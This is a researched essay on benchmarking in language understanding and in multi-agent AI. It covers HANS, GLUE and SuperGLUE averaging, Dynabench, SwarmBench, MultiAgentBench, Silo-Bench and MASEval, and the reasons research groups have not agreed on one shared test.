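McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked what rule a model had learned when it did use both sentences. They suspected the rule was that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and 261 contradict it, so a model that adopts it would still label most of these examples correctly.

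The HANS test has 30,000 examples, generated from sentence templates, that cover the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer in half of the examples and fails in the other half. The smaller version of BERT had scored 84 percent on MNLI.

| Rule: the premise entails the hypothesis if | Example where the rule fails | BERT, rule works | BERT, rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
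| all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in every cell. Three linguists averaged 97 percent on HANS. Crowd workers also found it harder than MNLI, with 76 percent correct, but they did about equally well whether the rule worked or failed, so their errors had some other source. BERT's pattern is what we would expect from a program that follows the rule.

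McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same types to the training data, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100 percent, and its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4 against 84.1). BERT had been able to represent the difference between who paid and who was paid, but training on MNLI had done little to make it use that difference. The improvement carried over only partly to another test where the rule fails. Accuracy rose from 28 to 73 percent on that test's short comparative sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent on its long ones.

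HANS consists of artificial sentences chosen to expose a weakness, so its scores don't measure how often BERT would fail on ordinary text. They show that a model could score high on MNLI while relying on a crude shortcut, which is a failure of construct validity. A new test set built the same way as the old one, like the one for ImageNet, would not have revealed the shortcut.

### Repairing the benchmarks or changing them continually

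By 2021 there were two main proposals for what to do next. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, proposed keeping fixed tests but improving them, and set out four requirements. A higher score should be strong evidence of greater ability at the task. The labels should be correct, with some way to handle items on which reasonable people disagree. The test should be large enough to detect differences that matter. And a benchmark should not favor models with harmful social biases.

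Their point about disagreement also applies to the human baseline. A person asked whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich" gives their own opinion. A model trained on thousands of labels can learn which opinion most annotators hold, and so outscore any one of them without understanding the sentences better.

Test sets need to grow as models improve, which makes them more expensive. An increase from 80 to 81 percent removes a twentieth of the errors, and a few thousand test items can detect it. An increase from 98 to 98.1 percent also removes a twentieth, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 inference examples, each judged by ten people, would cost more than $1 million, even at 45 seconds per judgment and $15 an hour. They thought a rich field could afford this occasionally, but probably only for a few widely spoken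 languages.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed a test that changes as models improve. On its web platform, a person writes an example meant to fool a current model, and other people check that it is valid. The successful examples become test and training data, and a stronger model replaces the old one for the next round. Across the platform's four initial tasks, the share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check ranged from 33 percent for inference to 44 percent for hate speech. Models that scored above 90 percent on SNLI and MNLI could not exceed 50 percent on the later rounds of an inference set collected this way.

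Bowman and Dahl object that such a test can reward a model for being different rather than better. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but never the same ones. If the test keeps only the questions the first model missed, the first scores 0 percent and the second 100 percent. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest targeting several different models. They also recommend scoring new models on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, since a model may lose an old ability while it gains a new one.

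Their method also costs more, about $1.00 per validated example against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and the price rises as models become harder to fool. The extra expense might be worthwhile if the tests last longer, but a test that changes every round has no stable version on which results can accumulate. *Dynatask* (2022) describes teams at Facebook, Stanford and the University of Maryland using the platform for their own projects, including sentiment analysis and quiz questions. The platform therefore had outside users, but it is a tool for making benchmarks, and their use of it didn't give the field a common score.

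### What an average hides

In GLUE's first results, which of two baselines wins depends on the weights. One was a network trained separately on each task, with ELMo and a mechanism for comparing words across a pair of sentences. The other was GenSen, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to use. STS-B, in the table below, is a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

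| | CoLA | STS-B | Other seven tasks | All nine, equal weights | Without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained network | 35.0 | 54.0 | 72.9 | **66.5** | 70.5 |
| GenSen | 7.7 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 66.2 | **73.5** |

On seven of the tasks, the two systems have almost the same average score. The network wins overall because it does better on CoLA, which tests grammar judgment. GenSen leads if CoLA is left out, or even if it counts 85 percent as much as each of the other tasks. Neither ranking is wrong, since GenSen is the better choice for finding similar questions but not for building a grammar checker.

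The tasks are also scored in different units. CoLA uses a correlation, on which guessing scores 0, while guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task scores 50 percent. The first systems ranged from 0 to 35 on CoLA but only from 80 to about 90 on SST-2, the film-review task, so equal weights gave CoLA much more influence on the ranking. Wang and colleagues kept equal weights for SuperGLUE because they lacked "a fair criterion" for choosing others.

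DeBERTa's win over people on SuperGLUE also depended on averaging the task scores. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) gives the model's score on each task as a share of the human score. The model was ahead on three of the eight tasks and behind on five. It led by 1.6 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 3.1 percent on ReCoRD, which asks for a missing name in a news story. Its largest lead was 13.6 percent on MultiRC, where a program must mark every correct answer to a question about a passage. Without MultiRC, people would have stayed ahead by about 0.7 points. The human score on MultiRC came from an earlier study that used only part of the test set.

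Small samples add to the doubt. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that SuperGLUE's makers used only 100 items per task for the human scores they collected themselves. The human score on BoolQ was 89 percent, with a standard error of about three points, twice DeBERTa's lead on that task. *DeBERTa* reports an overall score of 90.3 for an ensemble of models and 89.9 for a single model, which is 0.1 points above people. The pronoun task has only 146 test items, so one more correct answer on it raises the SuperGLUE average by almost 0.1 points. The models had clearly come close to the crowd workers' scores, but the exact date they passed them means little.

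### How researchers compare language models now

GLUE's entrants fine-tuned their models on each task's training data, whereas users of later models mostly describe a task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. A SuperGLUE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), DeBERTa averages 68.4 on SuperGLUE with one example per task in its prompt, close to the 68.9 of OpenAI's far larger GPT-3. After fine-tuning, DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher.

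As of December 2026, no single suite plays the role GLUE did. Developers report results on separate tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and expert knowledge, and replace the tests as they saturate. Some organizations combine several tests into an index, but each chooses its own tests and weights. Language research still has shared benchmarks, since many tests are widely used, but it no longer has one average score that everyone tries to raise.

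## Which multi-agent tests exist, and is any of them a common standard?

Researchers who study teams of agents share few tests, unlike language researchers. Only one test, a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II, became the standard in its community, which works on trained agents. There is no comparable standard for teams of language-model agents, although researchers keep publishing new tests for them.

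### Trained agents and robots

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) is the usual test for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. Researchers also use Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints; Overcooked, a game set in a shared kitchen; and Melting Pot, a suite of social situations with unfamiliar partners. These tests score agents by the reward they collect. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) object that such scores don't show whether agents followed written instructions, and say that the field has no standardized benchmark for coordination through language.

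RoboCup is a much older robot soccer contest, whose founders wanted a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. Each contest ranks only the teams that enter that year, so a first place is weak evidence of progress since the year before. Some leagues hold part of the problem constant. For many years, all teams in the Standard Platform League used the same model of robot, and only their programs differed. In the simulation league, programs play each other on a server, so an old program can face a new one years later. This makes it possible to compare teams from different years, but it leaves out motors, cameras and falls. In every league, the result also depends on skills other than teamwork. A team may win because its robots walk faster or find the ball sooner.

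The Robotarium at the Georgia Institute of Technology offers shared hardware instead of a contest. Since 2017, outside research groups have been able to send it programs over the internet, run them on its small wheeled robots, and receive the recorded data. This lets groups without robots take part, and lets different groups compare programs on the same machines. But each group brings its own task and measure of success, so the Robotarium is not a shared benchmark.

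Foraging, flocking and moving a heavy object together are recurring tasks in the swarm robotics literature. Researchers study them on platforms such as Kilobots, coin-sized robots built for large groups, and in simulators such as ARGoS. But researchers who study foraging still have to choose the number of robots, the size of the arena, the range of the sensors and the length of a trial, so the foraging scores in two papers can come from different tests.

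### Swarm tasks for language models

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced SwarmBench, which tests language models on five swarm tasks. The agents move on a grid. In Pursuit they corner a prey, in Foraging they carry food to a nest, in Flocking they move as a group, in Synchronization they act in unison, and in Transport they push away a large, irregular obstacle that blocks the exit.

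A separate copy of the language model controls each agent, and no orchestrator directs them. Each agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of grid squares around it and the messages it received in the previous round. It then chooses an action and may broadcast a short anonymous message to its neighbors. By default, it remembers its last five observations.

None of the thirteen models tested was best on every task. Each model ran five times per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did well at Pursuit and Foraging, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in Synchronization. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero in Transport. Some agents crowded around the food and blocked one another. Others stayed in one area so long that the nest dropped out of their memory, and they had to find it again.

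The agents' messages affected what they did next. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict an agent's next action, the messages the agent had received were often more useful than what the agent had seen. But the content of the messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded, and the agents' movements were a much better indicator.

Ruan and colleagues also varied the field of view and the group size. Widening the view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 squares generally improved scores, but going to 7 × 7 added little. Sixteen agents did better than eight at Transport, where the agents' forces add up, but larger groups did worse at Foraging, probably because they got in each other's way. Pursuit scores were highest with twelve. So even within one simulator, a score means little unless the group size and field of view are given. The same surely applies to robot experiments in different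 laboratories, which differ in far more than these two settings.

### MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test with six scenarios. In four of them, which have 100 test cases each, agents work together to write a research proposal, build a structure in the video game Minecraft, find the causes of a database fault, or write software. In the other two, agents compete in bargaining and in Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the rest.

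The benchmark comes with a harness, the software that supplies the agents' prompts, tools, memory and messages. The harness offers four topologies, or patterns of who communicates with whom:

- a star, in which one planner assigns all the work and collects the results
- a tree, in which a top planner directs lower planners, who direct the workers
- a chain, in which each agent hands its decision to the next
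- a graph, in which connected agents talk to one another directly.

The scoring has three parts. The task score measures the final product. Fixed rules calculate it for Minecraft, Werewolf, database faults and code, and a language model grades research proposals and bargaining. The coordination score is the average of two marks, one for communication and one for planning, which a language model awards on a five-point scale after reading the record. The third part counts milestones. Each task has a list of intermediate steps, and a language model watches the run and notes which steps the team has reached and which agents contributed. With N agents and M milestones, and nⱼ for the number of milestones to which agent j contributed, the milestone score is

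KPI = (1/(N·M)) Σⱼ nⱼ

Suppose a task has four milestones and a team has two agents. If one agent contributes to all four and the other to one, the score is 5/8, or 0.625.

Under this formula, a team of N agents scores 1/N if exactly one agent contributes to each milestone, however well the team does. An agent working alone would get 1, while seven agents who divided the same work without overlap would get 0.14. Zhu and colleagues tried teams of one, three, five and seven agents on research proposals and found that the milestone score fell as the teams grew. They attributed this to the greater complexity of collaboration, but the formula may account for part of the fall.

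The main experiment compared five models, all with the graph topology. Task scores for three of them, on a scale of 0 to 100, are below with plain averages.

| Model | Research | Minecraft | Database | Coding | Bargaining | Werewolf | All six | Without Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 14.1 | **52.7** | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 0.2 | 53.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 19.8 | 48.0 | **57.6** |
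| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 | 9.2 | 28.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 36.3 | 47.3 | 54.9 |

Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score, but Llama 3.1 70B leads if Minecraft is left out. The winner therefore depends on a single task, as it did in GLUE's first results. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models (75.0) but the lowest task score. The researchers concluded that a model's own ability matters most for finishing the task, and that good coordination can't make up for a lack of ability.

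The comparison of topologies covered only research proposals. The graph did best, with the star close behind on task score, while the tree used many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and had the lowest scores. Group discussion of the plan was the worst of four planning methods. These results are useful, but they come from one scenario and from models that were already modest in 2025, so they don't show that one topology is better in general.

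### Silo-Bench

Some of MultiAgentBench's scores depend on a language model's judgment. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, avoids this by using problems with exact answers. It gives each agent a different piece of the data. In one problem, the agents must find the largest number in a long list. A program draws random numbers and divides them equally among the agents. Each agent sees only its own share, and every agent must end up with the correct answer.

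The test has 30 tasks at three levels, according to how much communication they need:

1. In aggregation tasks, such as finding the maximum, each agent can summarize its own share and one agent can combine the summaries.
2. In neighbor tasks, such as a moving average, each agent mainly needs data from the agents before and after it.
3. In global tasks, such as sorting the whole list, any agent's answer may depend on data that any other agent holds.

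Agents have no assigned roles and decide for themselves what to send and to whom. Liu and colleagues tested three models, six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents, and three channels: direct messages, broadcasts to everyone, and a shared file system. They ran each of the 54 configurations once on each of 30 tasks, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9 percent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent, and Qwen3-Next 8.2 percent. DeepSeek's rate fell from 62 percent on aggregation tasks to 12 percent on global tasks. No team of 50 or more agents solved a global task.

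To check whether the problems were simply too hard, the researchers also gave all the data to a single agent. They defined the relative coordination cost of a team of k agents as

RCC = 1 − SR(k)/SR(1)

where SR is the success rate. If one agent solves 80 percent of the problems and a team solves 40 percent, the cost is 0.5. For GPT-OSS-120B, two agents already lost between 15 and 49 percent of the single agent's performance, and at 50 agents the loss on the two harder levels was 80 to 100 percent. The single agent found global tasks only about 15 points harder than aggregation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the collapse. The comparison does give the single agent an advantage, because it needs no messages at all. It measures what splitting the data costs, which is relevant when the data would not fit into one model's memory.

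Liu and colleagues believe that agents mostly gather the information they need and then fail to combine it. They point to DeepSeek's partial correctness score on aggregation, which was 88 percent, 26 points above its success rate. But for aggregation, partial correctness counts agents whose answer is close to the true one. An agent could be slightly off because it reasoned poorly or because it was missing one share of the data, so the gap alone can't show which caused the failures.

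The best channel also depended on the model. DeepSeek succeeded in 40 percent of cases with broadcasts and 32 percent with shared files, while GPT-OSS did better with direct messages (20 percent) than with broadcasts (14 percent). A common standard would have to specify the channel, and any choice would favor some models over others.

### One name, several tests

Ruan and colleagues were the first of several groups to name a test SwarmBench. *SwarmBench* by Gao, Jin and colleagues (August 2026) tests how well models direct other agents. In November the startup Acyclic Labs launched a third SwarmBench. According to TrustList's *SwarmBench by Acyclic Labs* (2026), it measures how well a model hands out tasks and how well it anticipates upcoming work and starts agents on it early. The company found that more agents don't always help and that a poorly coordinated swarm can do worse than one agent.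 A fourth, the Council of Sovereign AI's *SwarmBench*, has a published protocol but no results yet.

These four tests share a name but are otherwise unrelated. A claim that a model scored 60 on SwarmBench would be meaningless unless it specified which test. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, adds to the confusion with an internal test called Kimi Swarm Bench.

Designers of new tests usually start from a gap in the old ones. Ruan and colleagues wanted to test agents with a narrow view and little communication, and Liu and colleagues wanted to test agents without roles. *ProtocolBench* (2025) criticizes MultiAgentBench and others for keeping the communication mechanism fixed, and introduces a test that compares mechanisms. *ForestBench* (2026) objects that there is no unified way to compare whole runs of a team. These complaints are reasonable, but each new test produces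 scores that can't be compared with those from earlier tests.

### The tests against the five criteria

The table compares the main tests by the five criteria for a shared benchmark.

| Test | Stable version | Held-out part | Reproducible scoring | Outside use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup | No, rules and leagues change | New opponents each year | Only in simulation | Yes, worldwide | Since 1997 |
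| StarCraft challenge | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, standard in cooperative MARL | Since 2019 |
| MultiAgentBench | Yes, but with many settings | No, the cases are public | Partly, a language model judges some scores | Limited | Since 2025 |
| SwarmBench (Ruan and colleagues) | Yes, at default settings | New grids on demand | Yes | Limited | Since 2025 |
| Silo-Bench | Yes, with fixed random seeds | New data on demand | Yes | Too new to judge | Since 2026 |
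| Kimi Swarm Bench | Outsiders can't tell | Closed | No | None | Internal |

The newer tests do well on the criteria their makers control. Silo-Bench's generator even improves on ImageNet and GLUE in one respect, since it can produce new problems whenever someone suspects contamination. But the newer tests are weak on outside use and track record.

### An audit of what the tests measure

A test could meet all five criteria and still not measure teamwork. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, examined this question in a survey that runs to May 4, 2026. An orchestration trace is a record of a team's run as a network of events, such as starting an agent, delegating a task, sending a message or stopping. Zhang audits tests on four dimensions:

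- Task success is whether the team got the right result.
- Parallel efficiency is how much time the team saves. If one agent needs 40 minutes and a team needs 10, the speedup is 4.
- Collaboration quality covers matters such as repeated messages and whether a debate reaches a resolution.
- Protocol overhead is the cost of coordinating, for example the share of all tokens that goes on messages and delegation. Zhang also includes the way one bad message spreads errors through a team.

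Zhang counts a test as made for multi-agent systems if it reports at least three of the four dimensions. Most tests in the survey report only task success. They include SWE-bench, in which programs fix bugs in real software, and WebArena, in which they use websites. MultiAgentBench covers task success and, depending on the scenario, part of the next two dimensions. TAMAS covers only safety, which Zhang places under overhead. Zhang found no open test that covers all four dimensions, and excluded Kimi Swarm Bench as evidence because outsiders can't audit it.

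The practical objection to scoring success alone is that a developer may raise the score as much by starting more agents and letting them all try the problem as by improving their cooperation. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, lists other things that such tests miss, including duplicated work and how a team recovers when one agent fails. He also describes two papers on software-writing teams whose results conflict. The papers used different tests and metrics, and he writes that the field "has no standard way to resolve the contradiction."

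Zhang's finding comes from a survey of 84 works, only 18 of them benchmarks, that Zhang selected to study how developers train teams. Zhang says the pool is curated, not exhaustive, and its table of benchmarks omits Silo-Bench and Ruan and colleagues' SwarmBench, which were both available by then. Including them would not have changed the result. Silo-Bench, for example, reports success, token use and the density of communication but no speedup. Gao and colleagues' later test covers accuracy, efficiency, cost and process quality, which comes much closer to covering all four, so a gap in what tests measure may be closing.

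The survey also gives clearer evidence that the field lacks a standard. Three methods for deciding which agent deserves credit for a team's result were each tested on different tasks. C3 was tested on mathematics, SHARP on tasks with tools, and M-GRPO on long research questions, so the published results don't show which method is best. ImageNet made this kind of comparison possible for image-recognition methods in 2012.

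### What the AI companies report

AI companies have reasons to measure teams of agents because they sell them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can run up to 300 subagents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls in one task. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports that it is 4.5 times as fast as a single agent working in sequence. This figure measures parallel efficiency, but outsiders can't compare it with a rival's. No open test in Zhang's survey involves runs of 4,000 steps.

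When companies publish a team's score, they tend to use a test designed for one agent. BrowseComp, which OpenAI created, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. R&D World (2026) compiled the following results from the companies' documents:

| Model | BrowseComp, one agent | BrowseComp, several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |

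Working as a team cut Mythos 5's errors by about 44 percent and Opus 4.8's by 27 percent. Natural20's newsletter *Mythos 5 just got released* adds that the 93.3 percent came from subagents that worked without waiting for one another. It also reports that teams scored better than single agents for the time they took, citing Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests. This is good evidence that teams help with searching the web quickly, a job that divides easily, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from coordination rather than extra computation.

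Other developers also report BrowseComp scores. R&D World lists 84.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives 83.2 percent for Kimi K2.6. BrowseComp is therefore the closest thing these companies have to a common test that some of them run with teams of agents. But each company uses its own harness, and the score counts only correct answers.

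Later announcements put little emphasis on teams of agents, although Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among the areas tested. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) highlights coding, reasoning and vision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer. The headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, code and cybersecurity, but not coordination.

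Many multi-agent tests exist, including open ones with reproducible scores. It is rare, though, for many independent groups to run the same version of a test, with the same rules for harness and team size, for long enough to show whether methods improve. The StarCraft challenge, used in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, has come closest. RoboCup has had many participants over many years, but its task is not fixed. As of December 2026, there is no such common test for teams of language-model agents. The score their developers most visibly share is on BrowseComp, which does not measure coordination.

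## What has kept research groups from agreeing on one test?

Research groups can test teams of language-model agents on the same questions and still get scores that can't be compared, because they prepare the questions and mark the answers differently. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these differences in *MASLab*. They rewrote more than 20 published methods, most of them for teams of agents, in one code base and checked each version step by step against the original program.

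### The same answers under five scoring rules

One of their data sets was MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Every method used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers scored the answers under five protocols. Two protocols use a language model to judge whether the team's final answer matches the known one. The other three, taken from earlier work, use fixed rules to find a final answer in the text and compare it with the correct one as a string.

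MAV, a method in which several agents verify proposed solutions, ranked first under one of the language-model protocols but tenth under the rule used by the makers of DyLAN, a rival method. DyLAN rose from fifth to third under that rule. AgentVerse, which recruits a team of agents for each problem, scored 79.0 under the language-model protocol and 25.6 under a rule modeled on the one from MATH's authors.

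Answer extraction alone can do this. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2, and the rule compares it character by character with the expression in a box. A team whose last agent writes "so the probability is one half" gets no credit, and a team that puts 0.5 in the box may get none either. AgentVerse's drop means that on at least 53 of every 100 problems, the rule rejected an answer the language model had accepted.

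When a rule and a language-model protocol disagreed, the rule was usually wrong. Huang and colleagues checked answers by hand and found that the two language-model protocols were right more than 98 percent of the time, DyLAN's rule 66 percent, and the other two rules 42 and 27 percent. Under such rules, developers can raise a score by telling their agents to follow the expected format, without making them any better at mathematics.

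The groups also differ in their data and models. MapCoder, a team of agents that writes programs, originally ran on a version of the HumanEval programming tasks that included example test cases, which other methods did not get. Averaged over ten data sets, AgentVerse and DyLAN beat a single model when all used Llama 3.3 70B (61.2 and 62.0 against 58.9), but lost to it when all used Qwen 2.5 72B (61.2 and 61.5 against 62.1). Two groups could therefore run the same methods on the same data with different models and disagree about whether a team helps.

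### ChatDev and MetaGPT

Meiklejohn describes conflicting results for ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both use teams of agents to simulate a software company. MetaGPT's agents pass structured documents from one role to the next, while ChatDev's agents talk in pairs. ChatDev's paper reports 88 percent executability for ChatDev and 41 percent for MetaGPT, though Meiklejohn attributes the second figure to MetaGPT's paper. MetaGPT's paper used a different scale and put MetaGPT ahead.

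| | Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT* | Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7, drawn from their own set of 70 | Their own set of 1,200 |
| Meaning of "executability" | People's rating, from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) | Share of programs that compile and run |
| MetaGPT's executability | **3.75** | 41% |
| ChatDev's executability | 2.25 | **88%** |
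| MetaGPT's running time | **541 seconds** | 154 seconds |
| ChatDev's running time | 762 seconds | **148 seconds** |

Each group found its own system more reliable and faster than the other's. Their different scales explain part of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues give a program that runs but has flaws a 2, while Qian and colleagues count it as a full success. ChatDev's score of 2.25 is therefore consistent with 88 percent of its programs running.

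The difference in scale can't explain MetaGPT's two scores. A program that fails to run gets a 1 and one that runs gets at most a 4, so an average of 3.75 requires at least 92 percent of the programs to run, far more than 41 percent. Something else must differ, such as the tasks, the version of MetaGPT or the language model, which was ChatGPT-3.5 for every system Qian and colleagues ran. Finding the cause would take a new experiment with both systems on the same tasks.

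Reusing another group's metrics does not always produce a fair comparison. *UA-ChatDev* (2026) presents an improved ChatDev and evaluates it with ChatDev's metrics. But its figures for the original ChatDev, including a running time of 148.2148 seconds, match those in the original paper to the last decimal. *UA-ChatDev* almost certainly copied them instead of running ChatDev again. The new system runs on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, so some of its gain over ChatDev may come from the newer models.

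### Results tied to a harness

These cases show the harm disagreement does, but they don't explain why it persists. Researchers have suggested that several practical difficulties are to blame. Most of these difficulties are well documented, but it is harder to show that they have kept groups from sharing a test, because none of the studies below asked groups how they chose theirs.

The best-documented difficulty is that scores depend on the harness. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three kits for building agents (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex). It kept the tools, topology, limits and scoring the same across kits, but left each kit's built-in prompts and error handling in place. The results below are for a set of travel-planning tasks for teams of agents, scored from 0 to 100.

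| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.0 | **85.8** | **74.7** |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **90.4** | 68.3 | 59.5 |

Across six sets of tasks, the choice of agent framework affected scores almost as much as the choice of model. The gap between the best and worst model in the same framework averaged 14.2 points, while the gap between the best and worst framework for the same model averaged 12.4. The model Haiku ranked first in one framework and last in another.

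The run logs show that one of the low scores resulted from combining smolagents with GPT-5-mini, and that neither would have caused the failure alone. Because smolagents requires a tool call at every step, GPT-5-mini kept asking the simulated user questions, of which the test allowed only five. When the model reached the limit, it misread the error message and repeated the call up to 23 times.

Emde and colleagues chose three models of similar ability. The choice of kit would probably look less important in a comparison of weak and strong models. They warn that such runs are noisy, and they have an interest in the result because they offer a tool for comparing kits. Still, the gaps are large, and Huang and colleagues found a similar problem. When AgentVerse ran on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, 57 percent of its failures on MATH were format errors, meaning that the team produced no final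 answer because the model's reply was not in the form the program needed.

A group that trained its agents in its own harness has even more reason not to move them to another group's for a test. Zhang points out that the harness determines what a model reads and which actions it can take, so a model trained in one harness is in effect a different agent in another.

But harness dependence can't be the whole explanation, because it also affects tests for single agents, and many groups still use one of those, the software-repair test SWE-bench. Harness dependence makes scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't stop groups from using the same tasks.

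### The cost of long runs

Testing agents costs far more than entering GLUE did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs of agents on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes a later version of that data, which covers 54 models and 13 harnesses. Only nine of the models have results on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing because the runs are expensive.

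Teams cost more again. Zhang estimates the cost of a run with K subagents as

C ≈ Σᵢ (Lᵢ·a + Tᵢ·b) + C₀

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens that subagent i uses, Tᵢ is its number of tool calls, a and b are the costs of one token and one tool call, and C₀ is the orchestrator's own cost. At the scale that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.6, Zhang expects a run to cost at least ten times as much as a short run by one agent, and possibly thousands of times as much. Training can multiply this, since a common method makes eight attempts at every problem.

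Huang and colleagues measured the difference on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require tools such as web search. With GPT-4.1, a single model without tools used 589 tokens per question and got 17 percent right. OWL, a team with tools, used 84,586 tokens, about 144 times as many, and got 34 percent right. Much of the increase in tokens comes from the tools rather than the teamwork. To save money, the researchers also limited OWL's retries and web browsing, so they tested a cheaper version than its makers had built.

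There may be ways to make testing cheaper. Emde and colleagues cite a technique that picks the most informative 1 percent of a benchmark's tasks and uses them to estimate the full score to within about two percentage points. If it works for multi-agent systems, many more groups could afford to take part.

There is good evidence that cost leaves gaps in the results. It is less clear that cost explains why groups choose different tests, because a group that pays for an expensive run on its own test could often have spent the money on running someone else's.

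### Tests inside companies, and credit for new ones

Some relevant tests are closed to outsiders, such as Moonshot's Kimi Swarm Bench. Zhang adds that OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding products run agents in parallel, but don't disclose whether they train the models to coordinate. The academic methods in Zhang's survey mostly involve runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports runs of thousands. A test that fits a university's budget may therefore reveal little about the commercial products, and outsiders don't know enough about them to design a better one.

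Companies keep some of their tests private, and nobody outside them can say whether they do so to protect an advantage, to keep the questions out of training data, or to avoid the work of publishing them. Other company tests are public, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp.

Another common suggestion is that researchers earn more credit for a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, counts 307 published agent benchmarks and cites forecasts of 500 to 700 by the end of 2026. Some code also appears to be poorly maintained. Huang and colleagues found that the official code for LLM-Debate, in which agents criticize one another's answers, did not run without changes and often failed to extract the answer. After they repaired it, LLM-Debate was among the best methods in their comparison.

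We would expect this pattern if researchers' careers depend on creating new benchmarks, but it has other explanations. For example, Qian and colleagues built their own set of software tasks because they knew of no public one suited to agents. Evidence that people get more credit for creating benchmarks than for maintaining them would have to come from hiring decisions or citations. Until someone collects it, the career explanation remains conjecture.

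### Tests that saturate within months

Groups may also hesitate to put work into a test that will soon be too easy. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best AI models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, so whether the test is already too easy depends on the setup used.

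ARC-AGI-3 tests single systems, and there is less evidence for teams. In Emde and colleagues' experiment, all nine combinations of model and kit completed between 92 and 100 percent of the research tasks from MultiAgentBench, which appeared only in 2025. The completion rate on those tasks no longer distinguishes even inexpensive models from one another. Scores on the benchmark's bargaining tasks ranged more widely, from 75.6 to 93.6.

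A benchmark can become widely used even if it is soon outgrown, as GLUE did when it became a standard even though systems soon passed its human baseline. Fast saturation makes it harder to build up a record of results over years, but it probably does less to explain why groups never adopted the same test.

### Common tools instead of a common test

Several groups are trying to make tests easier to share. MASLab collects multi-agent methods in one place. MASEval, a library by Emde and colleagues, lets a user run the same benchmark with agents built with different kits, using a small adapter for each kit. It cut the code needed to run two benchmarks by 83 and 91 percent. Its developers have tried it with teams of up to five agents.

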